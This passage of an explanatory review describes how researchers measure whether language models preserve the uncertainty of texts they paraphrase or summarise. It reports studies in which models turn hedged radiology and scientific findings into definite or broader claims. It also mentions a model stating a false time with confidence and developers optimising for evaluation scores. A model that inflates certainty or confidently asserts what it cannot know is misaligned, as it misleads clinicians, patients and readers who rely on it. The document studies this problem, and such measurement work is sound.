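# Measuring epistemic virtues such as uncertainty preservation in free-form model output

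## What does it mean for a text to preserve uncertainty?

A text preserves uncertainty when it summarises, paraphrases or simplifies a source without making the source's claims more or less certain. Researchers have begun to measure this in language models because a model can repeat every fact in a passage correctly and still present a suspicion as a finding. Preserving uncertainty is an example of what philosophers call an epistemic virtue, a good habit in handling knowledge. Others include admitting what one does not know and holding to a well-supported claim when someone pushes back. In free-form output the model writes in its own words and there is no answer key, so a person or a program has to read the text and label it.

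In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had language models paraphrase sentences from chest X-ray reports and then paraphrase their own paraphrases, up to five times. One source sentence read "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lung). In a later version the effusions "may be present", and in a still later one they "are present". The expressed certainty, or how sure the text sounds, increased even though the patient's condition was the same and nobody had looked at the X-ray again. The last version has no hedge, a word such as "could" that lowers expressed certainty.

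A single paraphrase can remove uncertainty. In another example from Belem and colleagues, a radiology report offered chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as one possible explanation for an enlarged space behind the breastbone, and the model's paraphrase attributed the space to the disease. A clinician who relied on the paraphrase might start treating a disease that the radiologist had only suggested. Belem and colleagues call a shift towards more certainty "inflation" and a shift towards less "deflation". They found one or the other in between an eighth and three quarters of outputs, depending on the model and the task.

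### Source, evidence and internal confidence

Whether a sentence sounds too sure depends on what one compares it with. For a paraphrase the natural comparison is the source text. Belem and colleagues write c(x) for the expressed certainty of a text x, on a scale from 0 to 1, and define the change as

δ = c(rewrite) − c(source).

Zero means that the rewrite preserved certainty, a positive value means inflation and a negative one means deflation. Nobody can measure c directly from a text, so in practice the question is which of the two texts sounds more certain. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, apply the same standard to hospital discharge summaries, radiology notes and pathology reports, and deliberately exclude the model's own confidence. The source standard is convenient because a coder needs only the two texts. But it doesn't test whether the source's certainty is justified,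 so a faithful paraphrase of an exaggerated press release still counts as preserving certainty.

A stricter test compares the text's wording with the evidence. Medical reviewers do this with GRADE, a scheme for rating how far a body of studies supports a conclusion. The rating accounts for risk of bias, imprecision, inconsistency, indirectness and publication bias, and it determines the wording. As *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs* describes the scheme, a treatment "reduces" a risk when certainty is high, "probably" reduces it when certainty is moderate and "may" reduce it when certainty is low. At the lowest rating, the reviewer writes that the effects are very uncertain. This test requires someone to appraise the trials, because the right hedge depends on them and not on what an earlier text said about them.

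The remaining standard is the model's internal confidence, and it needs some machinery. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, estimate it by asking the same question again and again. If a model gives an answer A, they draw 20 further answers and compute

conf(A) = 1 − (share of the further answers that contradict A).

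They then compare conf(A) with decisiveness, dec(A), the probability a reader would give to A based on the response alone. The faithfulness of a response is 1 minus the average gap between dec and conf over all its assertions. It falls equally whether the model hedges an answer it gives consistently or states flatly an answer that varies when the question is repeated.

Their example shows how the standards can conflict. Asked about Barack Obama, a model replies that he is an American politician and adds that it thinks he was born in 1961 but is not sure. Suppose that half of the 20 further answers give some other year. Confidence in 1961 is then 0.5, and if a reader also takes the hedged wording to mean about even odds, the assertion scores a perfect 1. A flat "born in 1961" would score only 0.5. But Obama's year of birth is thoroughly documented, so by the evidence standard the model should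 have stated it without a hedge. If the model had been summarising an encyclopaedia entry that gave the year as plain fact, the hedge would also count as deflation under the source standard.

An evaluation therefore has to fix its standard before labeling begins, because the same sentence can get opposite labels under different standards. For uncertainty preservation, the standard is the source. The choice matters because the evidence so far suggests that the standards often disagree. Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, found only a weak correlation between how assertive people judged a model's explanations to be and the model's internal certainty. Belem and colleagues tested whether models inflate the certainty of claims they already believe, and found no meaningful relation between a model's belief in a claim and how it changed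 the claim's certainty (a rank correlation of about −0.1).

### Accuracy and calibration

Preserving uncertainty is different from getting the facts right, so an accuracy score cannot measure it. Suppose a later scan shows that the patient did have effusions. The paraphrase "are present" was true, but it was still inflated because the radiologist had not committed to it. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) makes the general point that a model can often be correct yet epistemically dishonest, or sometimes wrong yet honest.

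Numerical calibration is easier to confuse with expressed certainty. A model is calibrated if its confidence figures match how often it is right, so about 70% of the answers it rates at 70% should be correct. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers 50 trivia questions at 70% confidence and gets exactly 35 right, for a calibration error of zero. But the user never sees the confidence figures. Every answer takes the form "The answer is X", with no hedge, so a user who believes the answers will be wrong 30% of the time.

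In this literature, "calibration" can also mean the match between wording and confidence. Ghafouri and colleagues use "epistemic calibration" in one place for the fit between a model's wording and its internal confidence, and in another for the fit between its wording and its correctness. A model could do well on one of these standards and badly on the other.

### Certainty and scope

A rewrite can also overstate a claim without making it more certain, by widening its scope, which is the range of people, times or cases to which the claim is said to apply. Writers limit scope with phrases that look like hedges. For example, one of the scientific findings in Belem and colleagues' data is that trying juveniles in adult courts "may reduce offending in some circumstances". Removing "in some circumstances" would extend the claim to all circumstances but leave it tentative, whereas removing "may"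 would make it definite about some circumstances.

Real paraphrases often change both certainty and scope. In one source sentence, three in four participants in a study "perceived the advertisements to breach" at least one rule on alcohol advertising. A Claude model rewrote this to say that three quarters of them "identified alcohol advertisements as violating" the code. This raised the certainty, because "identified" implies that the violations were real, while "perceived" reports only the participants' opinion. It also widened the scope from "the advertisements", presumably the ones in the study, to alcohol advertisements in general. Belem and colleagues reasonably list the pair as an example of inflated certainty, but a coder who could give only one label could not also record the wider scope.

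The size of an effect is also separate from how certain the evidence for it is. *There is life beyond the statistical significance* reports that Cochrane, a publisher of systematic reviews, suggests phrasings that vary the two independently. Moderate evidence of a large effect is written as "probably results in a large reduction". Strong evidence of a small effect is written as "reduces" followed by "slightly", so a coder who reads "slightly" as a sign of doubt has misread the sentence.

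### When a behaviour counts as a virtue

A virtue is more lasting than a single act of preserving a hedge. DeVilling, drawing on the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, describes epistemic virtues as character traits that lead towards the truth, such as carefulness, open-mindedness and humility. DeVilling also draws on Roberts and Wood's work on intellectual humility, which holds that a humble person recognises the limits of their own understanding and asserts no more than their position supports. Because language models do not obviously have characters, DeVilling proposes to treat the virtues as dispositions in a model's output, such as hedging in proportion to confidence and declining to assert what it cannot justify. Philosophers who think that virtue requires caring about the truth will find this definition too weak, but the objection matters little for measurement because a coder has only the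 text to judge either way.

Other writers on AI use similar definitions. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* describes epistemic honesty as a disposition to assert what is warranted, qualify what is uncertain and withhold what one does not know. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) lists intellectual humility alongside truthfulness and a readiness to revise beliefs.

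One response is weak evidence of a disposition, which is a tendency across many occasions. DeVilling reports asking a commercial model in October 2024 for the time in Tokyo. It answered 3:47 PM, then apologised when challenged and explained that it had no access to real-time data. A coder who saw only the second reply would have rated the model as humble. Testing only uncertain sentences can also mislead, because a model that added "may" to everything would preserve every "may" in a source. This habit would show only in how the model handled confident sentences.

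The meaning of a hedge can also shift between settings. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) measured each of 13 models' average confidence when it used a particular hedge, then used those averages to predict the model's confidence in new sentences. The typical error was 0.08 to 0.16 on a scale of 0 to 1 within the same dataset, and 0.12 to 0.29 across datasets, so "probably" may stand for different levels of confidence in different kinds of task. Psychologists make a similar distinction in people. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) describes the prevailing view that humility about a particular issue varies with the situation while general humility hardly changes, though that study set out to show that general humility can change too.

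Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025), an essay on tools that might help people work out what to trust, proposes testing AI systems for such dispositions with "epistemic virtue evals". It recommends an open set of tests for calibration, clarity, precision, bias, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and manipulation, with regular public rankings that journalists could use. Some of the tests are fairly concrete. To detect bias, an evaluator would change only the organisation or ideology attached to a position and see whether the model's verdict changes. To test precision, a program in "pedantic mode" would extract every claim that a careful reader could reasonably attribute to the model and check each one against sources.

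Uncertainty preservation is not on Forethought's list by name. Pedantic mode comes closest, since it would flag a paraphrase that says "are present" when the source does not support that claim. The clarity test could discourage preserving uncertainty, because it penalises "hedging that hides commitments", and a crude version would mark a model down for faithfully copying a radiologist's "could". Forethought recognises that developers may optimise for the score instead of the virtue, and suggests varying the methods occasionally. It also argues that a test can be useful without fully capturing the virtue. That seems right, but it leaves open how to tell a useful partial test from a misleading one.

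### From a virtue to a label

Social scientists have long asked this question and have a vocabulary for it. A construct is the property an evaluation is meant to measure but that nobody can observe directly. A codebook sets out the categories, rules and examples for labelling texts. A coder is the person or program that applies the codebook, and a coding unit is the piece of text that receives one label.

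Du and colleagues' benchmark measures the preservation of diagnostic uncertainty. Their coding unit is smaller than a sentence and pairs a cue with the condition it qualifies, such as "cannot be excluded" with "pulmonary embolism" (a clot in the lung). The codebook sorts conditions into five levels: certainly absent, probable, possible, indeterminate, and mentioned only as something to check for. Each level has a list of cues, and a program finds the pairs by searching for those phrases. Du and colleagues chose this program over a language model because they did not want the same kind of system to both write the labels and be tested. Two of the researchers then checked 891 of the pairs by hand and judged 82% correct on average.

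A codebook also determines what counts as a change. Belem and colleagues describe the step from "could be" to "may be present" as part of a gradual strengthening. In Du and colleagues' codebook, "could" and "may" both belong to the level "possible", so the same step would count as perfect preservation. Neither choice is unreasonable, but they would produce different results from the same paraphrase.

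Labels are also judged by their reliability and validity. Reliability is how far repeated or independent coding gives the same labels, and several statistics measure it. Validity is how far the labels capture the construct. Reliable labels are not necessarily valid, but people may take reliability as a sign of validity, partly because reliability is much easier to demonstrate.

A measure can be perfectly reliable and still miss a loss of uncertainty. If a program measures uncertainty by counting the word "may", its counts will agree across repeated runs and across versions written by different people. In the effusions example, the source uses "could" and scores 0, the intermediate paraphrase scores 1, and the last version, which states the effusions as fact, scores 0. The program would therefore detect no change between the source and the last version.

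Counting hedge words can also overstate how much uncertainty a text has lost. A paraphrase that changes "may serve" to "could function as" keeps nearly all of its uncertainty, even though its only "may" is gone. A longer list of words helps. Du and colleagues' list has 91 cues, including 30 for the level "possible" alone. One is a bare question mark, which clinicians use for a condition they have yet to check. However, such lists don't work well across domains. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) notes that hedge detection depends heavily on the domain, and that existing work does not separate hesitancy performed for effect from a real signal of doubt.

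A rewrite can change how certain a text sounds without adding or removing a hedge. A Gemini model rewrote a finding that began "We show" to say that the analysis "proves" it, which raised the certainty, but neither version contained a hedge for a program to count. Yona and colleagues object on similar grounds to scoring an assertion by whether a hedge accompanies it, so they define decisiveness by the probability a reader would assign to the assertion. That definition is much closer to the construct, but it loses the perfect repeatability of counting words, because two careful readers of the same sentence may assign different probabilities.

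## How often do language models change the certainty of what they rewrite?

Readers who assign different probabilities to a sentence may still agree about which of two sentences sounds more certain. Belem and colleagues base their measure on that easier judgement. They ask a model judge (a language model prompted to label texts, here OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini) whether a source or its rewrite presents its main finding more confidently. The judge picks one of five answers, from "Clearly A" through "No Clear Difference" to "Clearly B". Because models can favour a text for its position, the researchers ask again with the order swapped. If both answers favour the same text by different amounts, the researchers keep the weaker one. If the answers conflict, a stronger model, GPT-5.1, reviews the reasoning behind both.

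Each rewrite ends up with a score s between −2 (the source is clearly more certain) and +2 (the rewrite is clearly more certain). The headline figures are shares of all rewrites:

distortion rate = share with s ≠ 0

inflation rate = share with s > 0

deflation rate = share with s < 0

Dividing the inflation rate by the deflation rate shows whether a model more often raises or lowers certainty. A model that inflates certainty in 30% of its rewrites and deflates it in 15% has a distortion rate of 45% and a ratio of 2.

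### Rates for single sentences

Belem and colleagues had five models rewrite 397 findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. They chose half of the X-ray sentences for sounding certain and half for sounding uncertain. The models paraphrased all the findings and sentences. They also rewrote each finding as a sentence for the New York Times and put the X-ray sentences into simpler language. The rate at which they distorted certainty ranged from 37.5% to 75% on the scientific findings, with an average of 51% for paraphrasing and 64% for news rewriting. On the X-ray sentences it ranged from 12.5% to 38%.

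Most of these shifts were slight. In news rewriting, individual models' distortion rates ranged from 44% to 75%, but fell to between 4% and 16% when Belem and colleagues counted only rewrites that the judge rated clearly more or clearly less certain. The appropriate threshold depends on the use, since a slight strengthening that may not matter in a newspaper may matter a great deal in a radiology report.

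Three of the five models inflated the certainty of scientific findings 1.5 to 2 times as often as they deflated it, while GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 were roughly balanced. On X-ray sentences, four models inflated more often than they deflated, and Llama did the reverse. Tentative sentences have more room to become certain, which could skew these ratios, so Belem and colleagues compared equal numbers of very tentative and very confident findings. Every model except GPT-5.4 nano inflated between half and three quarters of the tentative findings, while models deflated 20% to 50% of the confident ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite also inflated about a fifth of the findings that were already confident.

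Shorter rewrites were more likely to inflate certainty, possibly because models drop hedges to save words. But Belem and colleagues found that even among rewrites within one word of the source's length, several models inflated the certainty of about half of their news sentences.

### Repetition, larger models and better instructions

In the paraphrase chains described earlier, nearly all the distortion of scientific findings appeared at the first paraphrase and the rate then levelled off, but inflation of X-ray sentences kept growing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had inflated 20% of the X-ray sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five, while deflation barely changed for any model. The X-ray sentences had about three times as many hedges per hundred words as the scientific findings, so each round may have had more left to remove, although Belem and colleagues did not test that explanation.

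Larger models had lower distortion rates in some families but not in others. In news rewriting, the rate fell from 75% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 56% for Claude Opus 4.7, and from 75% for the smaller of two Gemini models to 70% for the larger. GPT-5.4 had a rate of 46%, slightly higher than its smallest version (44%). On X-ray paraphrases, the three Claude models all had rates between 27% and 29%, and the medium-sized GPT model (11%) did better than the full one (19%). The researchers ran these tests between March and May 2026, so the results don't cover models released later that year.

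Instructions reduced the distortion but did not eliminate it. Belem and colleagues added three to the prompt, one at a time: preserve the meaning, do not hallucinate, and preserve the degree of certainty. With all three, average distortion fell from 51% to 40% in paraphrasing and from 64% to 42% in news rewriting. The first two hardly changed inflation in paraphrasing (26.7% to 24.6%) but reduced it in news rewriting from 39.7% to 30.7%. Only the third removed the tilt towards inflation. In paraphrasing, it lowered inflation to 19.4%, about level with deflation. An evaluation that reported only the average shift in certainty would therefore have shown almost no remaining problem, even though two in five paraphrases still differed from their source in certainty.

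### Diagnoses in longer clinical documents

A model has little need to leave anything out when it rewrites a single sentence. Du and colleagues tested a more realistic task, in which three models summarized 1,200 clinical documents for the next clinician and, separately, rewrote them in plain language for the patient. The documents were of six kinds, including discharge diagnoses and pathology reports, and contained 9,184 of the cue-and-condition pairs described earlier. For each pair, a program searched the model's output for the condition and, if it was there, compared its level of certainty with that in the source.

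The three models did both tasks with a plain prompt and with a guarded prompt containing instructions to use only the source and not to turn hedged statements into definite ones. The table gives the range across models and tasks. Every row except the first gives the share of conditions that still appeared in the output.

| Outcome | Plain prompt | Guarded prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Condition still appears | 33–55% | 37–68% |
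| Same level as the source | 34–46% | 43–63% |
| Stated as definite, with no cue | 38–45% | 24–40% |
| Partial shift towards certainty | 4–6% | 4–5% |
| Shift away from certainty | 1–2% | 1–2% |

When the models changed how uncertain a statement was, they mostly removed the uncertainty entirely. The guarded prompt raised the share of conditions that kept their original level of certainty by 7 to 19 percentage points, with the larger gains in handoff summaries. An ordinary similarity score would have hidden nearly all of these changes. BERTScore, which compares the meaning of two texts, was between 82% and 86% for every combination of model and prompt.

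Du and colleagues also asked one of the models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to name the level of certainty in 500 short snippets, and it was right 78% of the time. They infer that models can recognise uncertainty but do not prioritise keeping it when they summarise. That is plausible, but the snippet test included definitions of the five certainty levels and the rewriting tasks did not.

The last four rows of the table do not add up to 100% because between 7% and 16% of the retained conditions fall under none of the four outcomes. It is unclear from the definitions what happened to these conditions. For example, a condition that changes from "absent" to "possible" is hard to place on a scale that treats absence as the most certain level.

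#### Claims that disappear

With a plain prompt, the output omitted 45% to 67% of the conditions, and the rates of preserved and lost certainty exclude these. Of all the conditions in the source, 11% to 24% kept their original level of certainty and 15% to 23% became definite statements.

A summary has to omit something, so leaving out a condition is not always a fault, but it can change how certain the remaining text sounds. Suppose a report says that a shadow on the lung could be pneumonia or a collapsed area, and the summary mentions only "possible pneumonia". The program records perfect preservation because the cue "possible" survives. But without the alternative, the reader thinks pneumonia is more likely than the radiologist suggested. Belem and colleagues' method for whole documents has the same gap, because its judge compares only content that appears in both texts.

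#### Paraphrases outside the cue list

A program that looks for fixed phrases may also miss hedges that aren't on its list. Du and colleagues explain how their program finds a condition in the output but not how it decides the level of certainty. If it uses the same cue list as for the source, it will miss some common hedges. The list includes "might be" and "might represent" but not "might have", so "you might have pneumonia" would count as a definite diagnosis.

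Absent conditions are a bigger worry, because they make up 3,233 of the 9,184 pairs. The list has only nine cues for absence, such as "no evidence of" and "negative for". A patient-friendly sentence such as "the scan did not show pneumonia" matches none of them, so the program would record a definite assertion of pneumonia. A few cues also belong to two levels. "Possible" and "could be" appear both under "possible" and under conditions mentioned only as something to check.

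The results are consistent with this concern. Plain-language versions, which depart furthest from clinical wording, scored worse than handoff summaries with every model. The guarded prompt also asked models to stay close to the original meaning and level of detail. That probably encouraged them to copy the source's wording, which would raise the score even if the earlier outputs had expressed the same uncertainty in other words. Both patterns could equally reflect real differences in certainty. The manual check of 891 pairs covered the extraction from source documents. A similar check of outputs that the program scored as definite would show how many still expressed uncertainty.

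### Why the clinical figures run from 2% to 45%

Belem and colleagues also had models paraphrase and simplify the full findings sections of 800 X-ray reports. Between 2% and 5% of the matched sentences changed in certainty, far below the rates when models rewrote single sentences.

They also scored the single sentences with a small classifier trained on data from *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (Wuehrl, Wright and colleagues, 2024). The dataset pairs 1,600 findings from scientific papers with reports of them in the news and on Twitter, and experts labelled each for certainty, generality, causal strength and sensationalism. The classifier takes one text at a time and assigns it one of three levels of certainty.

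| Study and instrument | What it scored | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Belem and colleagues, model judge with matching | Every matched sentence in whole X-ray findings | 2–5% changed |
| Belem and colleagues, three-level classifier | Single X-ray sentences, half of them uncertain | 3–13% changed |
| Belem and colleagues, pairwise model judge | The same set of single sentences | 12.5–38% changed |
| Du and colleagues, cue matching | Conditions that had a cue and still appeared in the output | 38–45% stated as definite |

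Only the classifier and the pairwise judge scored the same models on the same task, so only the difference between their results is clearly due to the instrument. The judge found changes in certainty in 29% of X-ray paraphrases by Claude Haiku 4.5, and the classifier found them in 13%. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the figures were 24% and 6%. The judge's rates were thus two to four times the classifier's. Much of the gap probably comes from small shifts. The judge can detect these by comparing two texts side by side, but the classifier misses them unless they move a text from one certainty level to another.

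A simpler explanation for part of the low rate in whole reports is that most of their sentences are plain descriptions, whereas Belem and colleagues deliberately filled half of their single-sentence sample with uncertain sentences. Models inflated the certainty of 25% to 30% of those uncertain sentences. If a report has about six sentences and one of them is uncertain, the same behaviour would inflate only 4% to 5% of all its sentences. The observed rate was 1% to 3%, so the mix of sentences could account for most of the difference. The rest might come from the matching step, which Belem and colleagues have not validated against human labels, or from models being more careful when they see the whole report.

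The gap between the pairwise judge and cue matching is harder to attribute to specific causes. Both studies included Claude Haiku 4.5, so a difference in models cannot fully explain it. The selection of texts matters again, because every condition in Du and colleagues' data comes with a cue. Comparing that data with only the uncertain half of the X-ray sentences is fairer and narrows the gap to 25–30% against 38–45%. The remaining gap could come from missed paraphrases, longer documents, heavier compression or the different tasks. Running both methods on the same outputs would separate these explanations.

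### How much of the distortion is noise?

The judge will give a nonzero score to some rewrites that preserve certainty perfectly. Belem and colleagues' preliminary tests give a rough idea of how many. They had models write 100 variants of scientific findings that were supposed to be as certain as the originals. An early version of the judge rated 9 of them more certain and 4 less certain, and gave conflicting answers on 25, so the false-alarm rate was at least 13%. When the stronger model later settled such conflicts on real rewrites, it rated about one in six as more or less certain than the original. If it had done the same here, the false-alarm rate would have been about 17%.

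A simple correction shows what this does to the results. Suppose the judge catches every real change and wrongly flags 15% of unchanged rewrites. If p is the true share of changed rewrites, then

measured rate = p + 0.15 × (1 − p).

A measured rate of 50% then implies a true rate of about 41%, and a measured 75% implies about 71%. Errors of this size would not overturn the findings on scientific text, but they matter more for the medical rates, some of which are as low as 12.5%. However, the false-alarm rate is probably lower on X-ray sentences, because the judge flagged only 11% of GPT-5.4 mini's paraphrases in total.

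These figures are rough because the variants may not have been perfectly matched, and the human coders who checked them often disagreed. There were 9 false increases and 4 false decreases, which might suggest that noise produces some of the apparent inflation, although these counts are tiny. The clear shifts are better evidence of inflation because noise should matter least there. Among them, four of the five models still inflated certainty 1.4 to 1.8 times as often as they deflated it in news rewriting.

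Belem and colleagues applied the same judge to news sentences that journalists had written about the same findings, and it rated 23.9% as differing in certainty from the paper. That figure includes real differences, because journalists do change how certain a finding sounds, so it is a rough upper limit on the judge's false alarms. The models' rates of 44% to 75% are well above it. The comparison is loose because the journalists may have read the whole paper or interviewed its authors, and they weren't asked to rewrite a single sentence.

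### Exaggeration by human writers

Researchers measured exaggeration in science news well before language models began writing it. *Association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the underlying papers and with 668 news stories. According to *Expert quotes and exaggeration in health news*, a later article that summarises the results, 33% of the press releases exaggerated a causal claim, for example by presenting a correlation as a cause. When the release was accurate, 82% of the news stories were too, and when it exaggerated, 81% of the stories also did.

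Much of the exaggeration blamed on journalists was therefore already in the press release. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016), in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, point out that scientists approve these releases and that exaggerated releases did not attract more coverage. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, a replication of the 2014 study, found that 27% of releases about correlational research made stronger causal claims than the paper did (95% confidence interval 21% to 35%). The human baseline may also be falling, since *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports that such overstatements became less common after this research appeared.

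A large study from the University of Michigan seems to conflict with the press release studies. The university's School of Information (UMSI, 2022) reported that journalists tend to temper scientific claims instead of exaggerating them. But the Michigan researchers measured how certain the writing sounded, while the press release studies looked for stronger causal claims, more direct advice and conclusions about humans drawn from research on animals or cells. If a paper reports a firm correlation between a food and a disease, and a journalist writes that the food "may cause" the disease, the journalist's sentence is more tentative than the paper but makes a stronger kind of claim.

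### Broader claims in science summaries

The same distinction matters for the largest of the studies on language models. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the abstracts and articles they summarised. They coded scope instead of certainty, and counted a text's conclusions as "generalised" if any of its result claims had one of these features:

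- a generic statement about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective"
- the present tense, where the past tense would limit the result to the people studied
- a recommendation for action, where the source only described a result.

In one example, a trial found that the drug dulaglutide, given weekly at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, whether or not they were already on certain other treatments. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for youths with the disease.

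The odds of a generalised conclusion were about twice as high in summaries of abstracts as in the abstracts, but the models varied widely. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalised conclusion. With a simple prompt, 89 of Llama 3.3's summaries did, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's and 46 of DeepSeek's. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for science summaries because its models' summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. That recommendation seems a little generous for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had 40 summaries with generalised conclusions, twice as many as the abstracts. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.064), but that is only weak evidence that there is no difference.

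Comparing totals can also hide changes that cancel out. When Claude 2 summarised 200 abstracts, it broadened the conclusions of 10 and narrowed those of 13, but the number with generalised conclusions fell only from 108 in the abstracts to 105 in the summaries. Belem and colleagues' distortion rate avoids this problem because it counts changes in both directions.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared model summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries of the same articles that specialists wrote for other clinicians in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The human summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they generalised conclusions. The odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in the model summaries as in the human ones. The gap would probably have been smaller if press officers had written the human summaries.

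### Do temperature and accuracy prompts help or hurt?

The studies appear to contradict each other on two practical questions. One is about temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each word. At temperature 0, a model always takes the most likely next word. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7, and they recommend the low setting. But Belem and colleagues found that always taking the most likely word raised distortion of scientific findings by 9% to 20%, mostly through inflation.

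Both results could hold if the most likely wording keeps a study's tense and population but drops its hedges. Peters and Chin-Yee note, however, that the overgeneralised claims often still contained words such as "suggests" and "may". In one of their examples, an abstract reported that, among patients having a hip or knee replaced, aspirin "resulted in" more blood clots than the drug enoxaparin. Llama 3.3 wrote that the study "suggests that enoxaparin is more effective". This turns a result in past patients into a general claim about the drugs, but it sounds less certain. Someone coding the summary for scope would therefore say it exaggerates the finding, though someone coding it for certainty might well say it understates it.

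But the studies also differ in their models, their tasks and the higher temperature they used for comparison, and any of these could explain the conflict. Only 400 of the 4,900 summaries were generated at temperature 0. If Belem and colleagues' result carries over to clinical text, it would help explain the high rates that Du and colleagues found, because Du and colleagues ran all their models at temperature 0.

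The studies also disagree about whether asking for accuracy helps. When Peters and Chin-Yee told models not to introduce any inaccuracies, the odds of a generalised conclusion nearly doubled. DeepSeek's count of such conclusions on the 100 medical abstracts rose from 46 to 87. In the other two studies, extra instructions reduced distortion, perhaps partly because they were more specific. A model told to avoid inaccuracies may not treat a change of tense as one, whereas "preserve the degree of certainty" specifies what to keep. Belem and colleagues' results support this explanation only in part. Their instruction about certainty was the only one that removed the bias towards inflating certainty, but their more general instructions about meaning and hallucination also reduced inflation in news rewriting.

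The difference between scope and certainty could explain the rest, but so could differences between the models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went against the trend and produced fewer generalised conclusions when asked for accuracy, 24 instead of 31. The coding unit could also be a cause, because Peters and Chin-Yee gave each text one label, and a single broad claim was enough to make it "generalised". If the accuracy prompt led models to write longer summaries, those summaries would be more likely to include such a claim, even if each sentence was no broader. Coding the same outputs claim by claim, with separate labels for scope and certainty, would show which explanation is right.

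## How can epistemic behaviour be coded when there is no source text?

A coder can check a paraphrase against its original, but most answers from language models have no original, so the evaluator has to supply a standard. If someone asks whether saffron tea helps with mild depression, for example, there is no source sentence to show how certain the answer should be. Some researchers compare the answer's wording with the model's own confidence. Others ask questions whose answers the model could not know, or have experts write down what a good answer would contain. A coder can also describe what the model did and leave someone else to judge it.

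### Comparing the wording with the model's own confidence

The faithfulness score of Yona and colleagues, described earlier, can be worked through for an answer that makes two claims. Suppose someone asks a model about a film, and it replies that the film came out in 1994 and was "likely" shot in Spain. Of 20 further answers to the same question, one contradicts the date and 12 contradict the location, so the model's confidence is 0.95 in the date and 0.40 in the location. A reader would take the unhedged date as certain (1.0) and might take "likely" to mean about 0.65. The gaps are 0.05 and 0.25, so

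faithfulness = 1 − (0.05 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.85.

Without the word "likely", the second gap would be 0.60 and the score would fall to about 0.68.

Averaging these scores over many questions can mislead. If a model never hedges, its average faithfulness equals its average confidence, so it would score 0.9 on questions easy enough for its confidence to average 0.9. Yona and colleagues therefore sort the answers into ten groups by confidence and weight each group equally. A model that never hedges then scores about 0.05 in the lowest group, 0.15 in the next and so on up to 0.95, for an average of 0.5.

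Yona and colleagues (2024) found that five GPT and Gemini models scored between 0.52 and 0.57 with an ordinary prompt, because none of them hedged. Asking the models to hedge when uncertain raised the best score to 0.70, but most scores stayed below 0.60.

Training works better than prompting. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) had three small open models answer each of 5,654 quiz questions ten times. They estimated the confidence of each answer from how many of the others contradicted it, and added a matching hedge from a fixed table. For example, "possible" covered confidence from 0.40 to 0.55 and "very likely" covered 0.80 to 0.90. They then trained the models on the hedged answers. When the hedge was part of the answer sentence, the scores rose from 0.52 or 0.53 to between 0.71 and 0.79. For the model they studied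 most closely, the gain carried over to two other sets of questions, and accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points.

However, a model could reach similar scores without tracking its confidence. If it worded every answer to suggest even odds, the gap would be 0.45 in the lowest and highest groups and 0.05 in the middle ones, and its score would average 0.75. Eikema and colleagues describe 0.5 as the score for wording unrelated to confidence, but only some such wording, like never hedging, scores 0.5. Their sample outputs suggest that the training did teach the models to vary their hedges. For example, one tuned model called Woody Allen "very likely" to be the director of one film and answered much less confidently about another. Still, a score in the 0.70s is hard to interpret without the correlation between wording and confidence. Yona and colleagues did examine that relationship in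 their best performers and found it weak.

The less confident answer was "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us." This is faithful to the model's low confidence, but it is an odd reply to the question of who directed the film. "I don't know" might have been more useful, but it would not have improved the score, because Yona and colleagues exclude unanswered questions from the calculation. The share of unanswered questions rose from 1% with the ordinary prompt to 10% when they asked for hedges.

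The measure captures whether an answer reflects the model's own uncertainty, but not whether the model's confidence is justified. A model that repeats a popular misconception in all 20 further answers has a confidence of 1, so it gets a perfect score for stating the misconception without hedging.

The score also depends on how accurately the judge interprets hedges. Yona and colleagues checked theirs against a survey of how people interpret 18 phrases. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, object that 18 phrases cannot represent the variety of ordinary hedging. They collected human ratings of much more varied sentences and tested the same kind of judge on 1,622 of those sentences. Its typical error was about 17 points out of 100 with GPT-5 and 20 with GPT-5 mini, compared with 7 for a small model trained on human ratings. However,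 the ratings probably show more agreement than there was among raters, because Tao and colleagues kept only about a quarter of them and discarded those far from the average.

### Does a hedge stand for the same confidence each time?

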